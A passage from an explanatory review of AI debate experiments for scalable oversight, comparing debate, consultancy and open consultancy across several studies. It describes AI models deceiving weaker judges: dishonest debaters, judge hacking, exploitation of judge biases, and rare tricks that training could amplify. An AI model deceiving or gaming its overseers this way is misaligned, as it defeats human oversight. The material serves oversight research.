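The questions were about the science fiction stories in QuALITY, which are typically about 7,000 tokens long. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly but fewer than half of the time-limited readers had. In each debate, one debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one.

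Two copies of a model read the story and argued for three rounds, writing simultaneously and using at most 150 words per round. Each could plan in a private scratchpad. Debaters marked their quotations, and software labelled each one verified if it matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and unverified otherwise. The judge couldn't see the story and had instructions to trust only verified quotations. An early version of those instructions didn't work well. When the researchers relabelled one side's quotations as unverified, a model judge's accuracy barely changed.

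Consultants again had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They could write up to 300 words per round, so the judge received up to 900 words under either protocol.

The team recruited 30 human judges at $35 an hour and kept 21 after a week of practice and a week of testing. They selected judges by their agreement with one another and the quality of their written explanations. They didn't use accuracy because it can't be measured on questions with unknown answers. In the main test, the 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and did not learn whether they were right.

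| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, was also the debater and the consultant. The 89% comes from QuALITY's own readers on its hard questions. That figure is probably too low for this test because the researchers had removed every question that an unhurried reader got wrong.

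Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and the difference is statistically significant both when they could question the models (p = 0.048) and when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001). The estimate of the 28-point gain over no help is less precise. A person can't judge the same question twice, so the unaided figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Michael and colleagues had attributed their better results to such questions and to debates having no fixed end, but the judges here did at least as well with three fixed rounds and no questions. In both experiments, though, judges depended entirely on quotations chosen by two opponents.

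Human judges were slightly underconfident after debates. When the researchers dropped verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet was still more than 98% confident. The researchers therefore ran each model judgment with the answers in both orders.

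### Making debaters more persuasive

The main method was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N candidate arguments each round. A program pairs each candidate with a placeholder argument in which the opponent only asserts that its own answer is better. A preference model, here another copy of GPT-4-Turbo without access to the story, then estimates how likely the debater's answer is to be correct. The debater submits the argument with the highest estimate. The method never uses the true answer, so it can select for persuasiveness even on questions that nobody has solved.

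In one example, the debater had to argue that a story's narrator does not consider a man who poses as an alien to be a hero. The preference model gave this answer a 99.98% chance with one candidate argument and a 95.4% chance with another, so the debater submitted the first. Almost any argument beats an opponent who offers no evidence, and the method doesn't test how well an argument holds up against a real reply.

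The team also tried critique and revision. A critic with access to the story writes several critiques of a draft, the preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. Debaters using this method were more persuasive than those giving a single draft, but less persuasive than those using best-of-N.

With different amounts of each method, Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters out of four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The debaters met in a tournament over 291 questions, arguing both sides of each question before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The researchers then calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *A* and *B*, the expected win rate of the first is

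1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Claude 2.1 without selection has a rating of 0 by definition. Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, and Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79. This 62-point gap gives GPT-4-Turbo an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.155)), or about 59%. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of −60, which is 201 points below GPT-4-Turbo and gives GPT-4-Turbo an expected win rate of 76% against it.

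Selecting debaters for persuasiveness makes judges more accurate only if it helps the honest side more than the dishonest side. The team also gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. When two copies of a debater meet, the judge's expected accuracy depends only on the difference between these ratings. A debater rated 150 on correct answers and 50 on incorrect ones has a gap of 100 points, which gives an accuracy of 64%. If selection adds 100 points to both ratings, the debater will often beat its earlier version, but accuracy stays at 64%. The 76% in the table requires a gap of about 200 points.

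### Opposite trends in debate and consultancy

In the tournament, selection helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The researchers also had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as the judge rose with the debater's rating. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were less accurate as judges, but their accuracy rose too. In consultancy, judges were less accurate when the consultants were more persuasive.

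The fall in judge accuracy under consultancy is partly arithmetic. Let *c* be how often the judge accepts an honest consultant's answer and *d* how often the judge accepts a dishonest one's. If half the consultants are dishonest, their overall win rate is *W* = (*c* + *d*)/2, and the judge's accuracy is (*c* + 1 − *d*)/2, which equals ½ + *c* − *W*. If *c* is already close to 100%, nearly every point added to *W* takes a point off accuracy.

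Fleming's small replication, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, used the team's published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection, and cost about $60. The judge accepted 97.5% of honest consultants' answers and 67.5% of dishonest consultants' answers. These rates imply 65% accuracy, but Fleming's table gives 57.5%, which doesn't follow from its own counts. Honest consultants could gain at most 2.5 points, so any large gain in persuasiveness would have had to come from the dishonest ones. To explain their own result, Khan and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier training to be helpful and honest had made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, leaving more room to improve at the latter.

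Honest debaters had more room to improve. Fleming found 82.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 40% for the judge alone and 85% for a judge who had read the story. With 40 questions, the standard error is about six points, so the result is compatible with the original 76% and we can't tell from it whether selection adds anything. But it suggests that debate can provide most of its benefit over the judge alone without selection.

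The evidence from human judges is thinner. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates between weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Accuracy was lower than in any of their experiments with GPT-4 models, but the debaters differed in model as well as in the amount of selection. In the GPT-4 experiments, which ranged from no selection to best-of-16, human accuracy on finished debate transcripts was always between 86% and 92%. These experiments don't establish that selection helps people judge, though differences in their questions and instructions could hide a modest effect.

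The two weaker debaters also produced very similar results with people, although their ratings were 139 points apart. People and models seem to differ in what persuades them, so a debater selected to convince a model may not be as good at convincing a person.

### Evidence or argument

The honest side probably has an advantage because the story contains more support for the true answer, so a debater who searches harder for convincing material gains more when defending the truth. Among versions of the same model, the more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, and stronger debaters generally used longer ones. Weaker debaters more often repeated or invented quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In a survey partway through the project, 81% of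 the 16 judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations.

Khan and colleagues tested this more directly by varying what the models could submit. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only quotations, less accurately when it saw quotations with arguments, and least accurately when it saw only arguments. The arguments therefore helped the dishonest side on balance. Crowdworkers had shown a similar pattern in 2022. The researchers kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find a debate more natural to read that way. They didn't test the quotation-only version with human judges.

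Longer debates didn't help the model judges either. They were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate as debates went on. If rebuttals were exposing lies, accuracy should have risen with more of them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from two opponents searching the story for evidence, and little from the quality of their reasoning about it.

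Better retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because honest consultants can quote the story too, and selection still helped dishonest consultants more. In debate, the opponent can supply a passage that a dishonest consultant would leave out. Among the candidate arguments behind best-of-16, the dishonest debater's also varied more in how convincing they were. Selection improves arguments more when the candidates vary more, so best-of-N doesn't inherently favour honesty. The honest side gained more here because the stories contained revealing passages and the judge could be sure they were real.

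Not every debate has verified quotations or debaters who know more than the judge. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story and the judge could not find out. They also found no benefit from debate in earlier trials where the judge could see everything the debaters could. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving notes that the debaters' advantage in these experiments was knowledge, and that in other tasks it may be reasoning.

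### The limits of choosing among sixteen drafts

Best-of-N sampling can only select arguments that the model already writes fairly often. Suppose a misleading trick would fool the judge every time, but the model produces it once in a thousand drafts. The chance that it appears among 16 drafts is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. Training could reward the trick whenever it appeared, until the model used it in most debates. A rise in accuracy up to best-of-16 is therefore weak evidence against rare but reliable tricks, which are the exceptions that the honest-judge assumption rules out.

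Persuasiveness also varied only modestly within the strongest model, GPT-4-Turbo. Its best-of-16 version beat its best-of-4 version only 53% of the time and was about level with its best-of-8 and best-of-32 versions. Differences between models were often much larger. For example, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 won 82% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8. Much of the correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy could therefore come from better models being better at finding passages. Selection probably contributes too, because accuracy still rises with persuasiveness when the comparison includes only best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

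Some evidence suggests that selection wasn't exploiting the judge. In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the judge, so selection could have favored arguments that appealed to its particular weaknesses. When Khan and colleagues used a different preference model, GPT-4-Base, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with persuasiveness. If selection had been exploiting the judge, accuracy should have suffered most when the same model filled both roles. At this level of selection, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences seem to have been a fairly good guide to the truth.

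However, the researchers had already blocked one way of exploiting the judge. When they asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, ratings rose with length, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer arguments even when they were worse. They therefore rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Without this limit, best-of-N would probably have selected for length. Developers can set such a limit for a bias they know about, but training may teach debaters to exploit other biases before developers discover them.

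Another problem is that debaters arguing for the wrong answer sometimes conceded, even when instructed not to. If a debater always conceded when it was wrong, the judge would be 100% accurate, but the experiment wouldn't test whether the judge can detect a lie. The team reduced these concessions by choosing instructions that raised debaters' ratings instead of judges' accuracy, but they could not rule out that models without training in honesty would argue better for the wrong answer. Fleming hoped to test such a model but couldn't get the modified code to work.

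All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models are better at finding evidence in a long text, which should help the honest side, but they may also be better at building a false case from real quotations. The 2024 results can't show which ability improves faster. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* optimizes the debaters more strongly by training them to win, again on QuALITY stories that the judge can't see.

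### Selecting the critic's arguments separately

Khan and colleagues selected both debaters equally strongly for persuasiveness, so their results don't show whether the judge needs a strong opposing debater or just any opposing debater. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, varied the amount of selection separately for each side in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). In its debates, a proposer writes its own solution to a problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and in some versions the proposer replies. The judge then estimates the probability that the solution is correct.

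The debaters were newer models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model with openly available weights. The 28 questions covered competitive programming, visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. The judge could see the whole problem, so it did not have to rely on quotations from a hidden text. The researchers measured how often the selected solution was correct. This can improve even if the judge's average accuracy does not, as long as the judge's scores tend to favour better solutions.

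For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and had the judge score the resulting debates. This cost about $500 per question, but it let them calculate the effect of different amounts of selection from the same material. If a proposer draws *n* solutions at random from a pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score, the solution ranked *r* from the bottom has a probability of being chosen of

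(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The critic's ranking is reversed, because the critic prefers critiques that lower the judge's score. The calculation first selects the critic's responses to each solution, then selects among solutions by how well they hold up against those responses. Best-of-N with a placeholder opponent leaves out the first of these steps.

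Without a critic, even modest selection of programs by the judge's score led to judge hacking, making the programs more convincing but less often correct. On the visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic, not itself selected, removed the fall in accuracy on the programming questions and generally improved results. Adding a reply further improved results on the programming questions and puzzles but worsened them on the Lean proofs.

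Also selecting the critic's best arguments made almost no difference on average. Arcadia Alignment treats this as inconclusive because selecting hard from a limited pool makes the estimates noisy, and the proposer may not have been under enough pressure to need a stronger opponent. The effect also varied by question. On half of the ten programming questions, a selected critic helped, mainly because it was more likely to find an input on which the program failed. On a question where even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, selecting the critic's arguments made the result worse.

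One of the helpful examples shows how little the judge may have checked. The program was supposed to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. It used a formula guessed from a single example. In a weak critique, the critic tested several small cases and claimed that the formula matched each time, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic claimed that for a star with two arms of length one, the correct answer was 4 and the formula gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula does fail here, but the correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first tip and then, on average, two trips of two steps each to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict because of a counterexample with an arithmetic error, so a critic who invented a plausible counterexample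 to a correct program might have convinced this judge just as easily.

A follow-up comment on the post separates the effect of averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques from the effect of picking the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on the programming questions when the proposer could reply. Extra critiques may therefore help mostly by averaging out noise in the judge's scores, which doesn't require an opponent who is trying to win.

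The experiment was limited by its small number of questions and by the researchers' decision to turn off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. A critic often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. The result may not apply to debates about hidden texts, where honest debaters lost mostly because they missed useful passages. A stronger honest debater would probably find more of those passages, but on a programming problem it would also have to get the judge to follow its calculation.

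## Language models judged by weaker models that see the same information

Supporters of debate worry most about cases in which a person has all the evidence but can't follow it. Debates about mathematics or programming problems, where the judge can read the whole question, are closer to this than debates about stories the judge can't see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported no benefit from debate in trials where the judge could read the whole question, but the judge in those trials was the same model as the debaters, so it was no weaker than they were.

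### Nine tasks and four judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger test that included weaker judges. They turned eight existing datasets into nine tasks of questions with one right and one wrong answer, and sampled 128 questions for each task.

Three of the tasks gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. These were the QuALITY stories, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles called BoolQ, and a version of GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions, in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the answer. Five tasks hid nothing:

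- GPQA without the explanations
- MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects
- TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular falsehoods
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with short programs as the competing solutions
- PrOntoQA, which asks what follows from a list of statements such as "Fae is a cat"

The ninth task, MMMU, consists of college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

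Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B, a small model with open weights. Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, each debater wrote four drafts and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. For each question, the consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

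Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task, although the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether the gap is statistically significant for the image questions. The comparison with judges who answered alone was much less favourable to debate.

| Judge | Hidden text: debate against answering alone | Visible text: debate against answering alone |
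|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues give most weight to GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. The results for those two judges are one small gain and one null result. The gain may be due to chance, because if debate had no effect and the four tests on visible text were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.037 about 14% of the time.

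### Why hidden text makes debate look better

When the text is hidden from the judge, debate can raise accuracy from near guessing just by passing on facts, but it passes them on imperfectly. Every judge did best on these tasks when it received the whole article. Even Gemma 7B, a weak model, did better with the article than with a debate between two strong models.

When the judge sees the same information as the debaters, they can only offer reasoning, and the judge has to follow it with the same abilities that were inadequate when it worked alone. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not use that point.

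The other 12 errors came from TruthfulQA and were more varied. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer, much as OpenAI's dishonest debaters had done with the word "iceberg".

Training may also put debate at a disadvantage. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers tune models mainly to answer questions directly, which makes judging a debate an unfamiliar task, and they suggest training judges for it. They also tried to help judges without training them, but showing the judge six worked examples made no significant difference. Asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relies less on the debaters' better reasoning. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

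The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker than Khan and colleagues had found. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters by their win rates in one-round debates, and all five had higher ratings when they defended the right answer. On hidden-text tasks, judges were somewhat more accurate with stronger debaters, but on visible-text tasks neither the ratings nor the accuracy varied much between debaters. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. As the researchers acknowledge, this is a mildly bad sign for debate as a training method if choosing among drafts is a rough substitute for training.

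### An adviser who chooses its own side

When the judge sees the same information as the debaters, the best-supported result is that debate beats consultancy. The value of that result depends on whether consultancy is a fair comparison. No sensible user would accept a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time, and Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy a weak baseline.

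Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the consultant choose. Suppose a judge accepts a correct adviser's answer 90% of the time and rejects a wrong adviser's answer 40% of the time. If experimenters assign the wrong answer in half the cases, accuracy is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 65%

If the adviser picks its own side and is right 90% of the time, accuracy is

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 85%

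The judge is no better at telling truth from falsehood in the second calculation. A debate that produced 75% accuracy would score ten points above the result with the first adviser and ten points below the result with the second. The 85% is also unimpressive, because a judge who accepted everything the second adviser proposed would be right 90% of the time.

Roger argues that if the true side of a question is easier to argue convincingly, an adviser trained with rewards for convincing the judge should learn to pick the true side, even if it would prefer to deceive. Developers then use the adviser's choice as the answer, so they need the judge only during training.

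This can work even when individual verdicts are very noisy. In one of Roger's toy models, an argument's convincingness varies from case to case, with a mean of ε for the true argument, a mean of −ε for the false one, and a standard deviation of σ for both. Debate compares one true argument with one false one. If their noise is independent, the true one is more convincing with probability Φ(√2 ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When ε is a tenth of σ, this is about 56%. An adviser who can't predict the noise still does better on average by arguing for the truth, so after training it would argue for the truth every time.

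A commenter on the post rejected the model's assumption that hearing the two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Someone can write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a lay judge might accept either one alone. The judge learns which is wrong by comparing them. If a false argument is as convincing as a true one when heard alone, a deceptive adviser can safely lie every time, while an adviser with an assigned side would at least leave the judge right half the time. Roger replied that debate will probably work better with very capable systems, but that when this starts to matter is an empirical question.

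A researcher who had worked on the experiments with assigned sides also replied, arguing that starting from 50% makes it easier to measure how much information each protocol gives the judge. The researcher had not personally meant it for practical use. A model trained through debate would also choose which answer to defend, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate.

Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy and open debate by sorting the transcripts they already had. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and kept the consultancies in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer Gemini had given. For open debate, they called the debater defending that answer the "protagonist", and the opponent still had to defend the other answer. Gemini's direct answers were right on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of visible-text questions and 71%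 of image questions.

Judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate on hidden-text questions. On other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy. But in open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge about equally whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. Such a judge adds nothing to the consultant's own accuracy, and if the judge also rejects some answers at random, accuracy falls. Judges in open debate were slightly less likely than those in open consultancy to accept a correct protagonist, but much more likely to reject a wrong one.

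Judges caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than with assigned sides, probably because the questions that a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. The 40% catch rate in the worked example would therefore be too high for open consultancy. Halving it to 20% would lower overall accuracy only from 85% to 83%.

These results don't test Roger's prediction, because Gemini 1.5 Pro picked its answers for correctness rather than by learning what the judge would believe. They don't show whether an adviser trained to convince would keep choosing the answers it rates as true.

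### Measuring the incentive instead of the verdict

A judge's accuracy depends both on how well it tells truth from falsehood and on how often the adviser is truthful. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd protocol in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered over 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions, so this protocol would score over 90% without any oversight.

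They propose asking how much more reward an agent receives for defending the true answer than for defending the false one. Let *p*(T) be the probability the judge gives the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and *p*(F) the probability the judge gives the false answer after an agent has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

log *p*(T) − log *p*(F)

If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of these probabilities is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

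This measure fits the honest-judge assumption better than accuracy does, because training acts on what an agent gains by switching from a lie to the truth. In the worked example, the adviser wins 90% of the time with the truth and 60% with a lie, a gain of 30 points whether it lies in half the cases or a tenth of them. Suppose the same judge picks the true side in 75% of debates. Switching to the truth then raises a debater's chance of winning from 25% to 75%, a gain of 50 points. Open consultancy is still more accurate, at 85%, because its adviser was already mostly right. When identical debaters speak simultaneously, the same debate shows how often the truth wins and how often the lie wins, so the measure contains the same information as judge accuracy. The earlier sections could therefore use accuracy to calculate a truth advantage for debate, but doing the same for consultancy is misleading.

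Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, with plausible wrong answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and the agents were two Claude models and DeepSeek-V3. Some of the Claude agents had a calculator, which the judge lacked. The researchers report a version of the measure based on squared errors, to avoid the infinities that logarithms produce. Their formula simplifies to twice the difference between *p*(T) and *p*(F), so the highest possible score is 2.

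| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone, agent rewarded for agreeing | 1.24 |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate gave the strongest incentive to tell the truth, but its lead over the judge's own opinion was modest. By that formula, the judge alone put an average of 62 points more probability on the true answer than on the false one, and the best version of debate raised this to 71. This gain is larger than one would expect from Kenton and colleagues' results on visible questions, but a test with one judge and 100 easy questions isn't strong evidence against those results.

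Consultancy did far worse than a single argument without conversation. The researchers conclude that talking to the agent made the judge easier to manipulate, but the instructions also differed. The researchers told consultants that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge, while agents giving single arguments got the same instructions as debaters. This difference may explain some of the drop.

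The measure is also an average, which can hide a few questions on which a debater does better by lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that later work should look at the worst cases. And the score for lying depends on how well a model lies when told to. A team at New York University ran into this problem when it asked people who couldn't program to judge debates about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team dropped the project after two pilots, chiefly because it couldn't get GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

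### A critic who is free to agree

One way to avoid that problem is to let no debater defend an answer it thinks is false. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a proposer write its own solution to a problem and a critic decide whether to agree with it. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker judge ruled whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of open consultancy, the same proposer defended the same solution without a critic, so the comparison isolates the critic's effect.

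The team used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A programming solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. For each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and must reproduce the output grid exactly.

Most solutions to the programming problems were correct, so a judge could look accurate by approving everything. The researchers therefore scored judges by macro-F1. For each of the two possible verdicts, let *h* be the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, *f* the number of times it gave it wrongly, and *m* the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Then

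F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all of them is 80% accurate, with an F1 of 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge who approves 68 of the 80 good solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 bad ones is also 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 is 0.71.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone by debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
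|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

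In the first three pairings, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. With Gemini, for example, wrongful approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts to 8.3%, and wrongful rejections from 0.8% to none. Reducing wrongful approvals is more useful for training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for it. In two Qwen pairings, the team also tried adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic. This made no significant difference with the larger judge and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller one.

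The first gain in the table depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judge. Their original prompt told it to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example of its own. A simpler prompt improved the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score in consultancy and left its debate score almost unchanged, which reduced the gain to 7.3 points. The researchers treat this smaller gain as the more reliable estimate, so the gains run from about 7 to 16 points. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt.

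These results are much better than those Elasky and Nakasako reported a few months earlier. In those experiments, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, mainly because judges tended to endorse a plausible argument when both participants were wrong. Part of the problem seems to have been errors in the answer key. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges endorsed wrong solutions 90% of the time with debate and 30% of the time when they saw only the answer. The later paper attributes this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. For example, one task asked for a series of dates with both ends included, which gives ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the correct output according to its test was nine. An automated review found at least one flaw in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. The team repaired the benchmark but ran its new experiments on other data, so it is still unclear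 how much better labels would improve the earlier results.

### When the critic helps

Debate helped only some pairings. Elasky and colleagues propose that it helps only if the critic is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The critic's advantage was close to zero in the two pairings without a gain (slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen models). In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that difference can't explain why only some judges benefited.

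For the second condition, the researchers had a Claude Opus model read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges did so in at least 88% of cases with consultancy and 91% with debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases with consultancy but only 31% with debate. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked the Claude model's labels, but a few labelling errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 82% to 31%.

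Two transcripts illustrate the difference. One problem asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was less than *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the program alone, it ran through the sample inputs and a trivial case and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a tree with three nodes, found that the sizes add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and saw that the program would accept an impossible total of 3. In the other transcript, the critic told the gpt-oss judge that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge wrote a table that said the program had a special rule for zero, which the code does not contain, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

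Checking can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. In another debate, the proposer and the critic both rightly considered a program correct, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them because of a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevents. Invented bugs like this one led the team to try the simpler prompt.

The best evidence that debate helps when the critic is more capable than the judge comes from changing only the judge. When the researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B and kept the same transcripts, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.80 when it saw only the solutions, but stayed at about 0.84 when it also saw the debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt, it fell to 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant. A judge as capable as the critic has little to learn from it. Gemini 1.5 Pro likewise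 gained nothing from judging debates between copies of itself.

Five pairings are still too few to establish a general rule. If three of the five benefit from debate, any unrelated characteristic that ranks the pairings has a one in ten chance of putting those three on top, and the team examined several characteristics. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from these results whether meeting only one would be enough. The three pairings that benefited were also the most capable. A later summary by Elasky and colleagues, which adds mathematics problems, says that debate helps above a threshold in the judge's capability. That threshold can't simply be the share of problems the judge solves, since Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of its puzzles and benefited, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not. But the puzzles are much harder, so the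 two figures aren't directly comparable.

In the successful pairings, rebuttals made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening did about as well as judges who read the full debate, and their verdicts matched on 94% to 99% of problems. Extra rounds also made no significant difference in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that, in the original theory, longer debates help only with more complex problems, so their school mathematics questions may have been too easy to need them. However, Arcadia Alignment found that a reply from the proposer helped on programming questions and puzzles. Rebuttals could also matter during training, which none of these experiments involved.

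The proposer–critic design also doesn't test the hardest part of the judge's task, which is evaluating arguments from a model that may be trying to mislead it. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after seeing the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge would have done about as well by simply adopting the critic's opinion. Relying on the critic was safe because it was mostly right and had neither an assigned side nor training to win. A judge that follows a better-informed critic this closely will do well as long as the critic is trying to be accurate, but these experiments don't show how the judge would respond to a critic that had learned to mislead it.

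## Human and model judges who start with a belief about the answer

Judges in the reading-comprehension experiments rarely started with an opinion about the answer. To test Irving and Askell's worry that debate could make a biased judge worse, researchers need questions where judges already favor one answer.

### Claims about COVID-19

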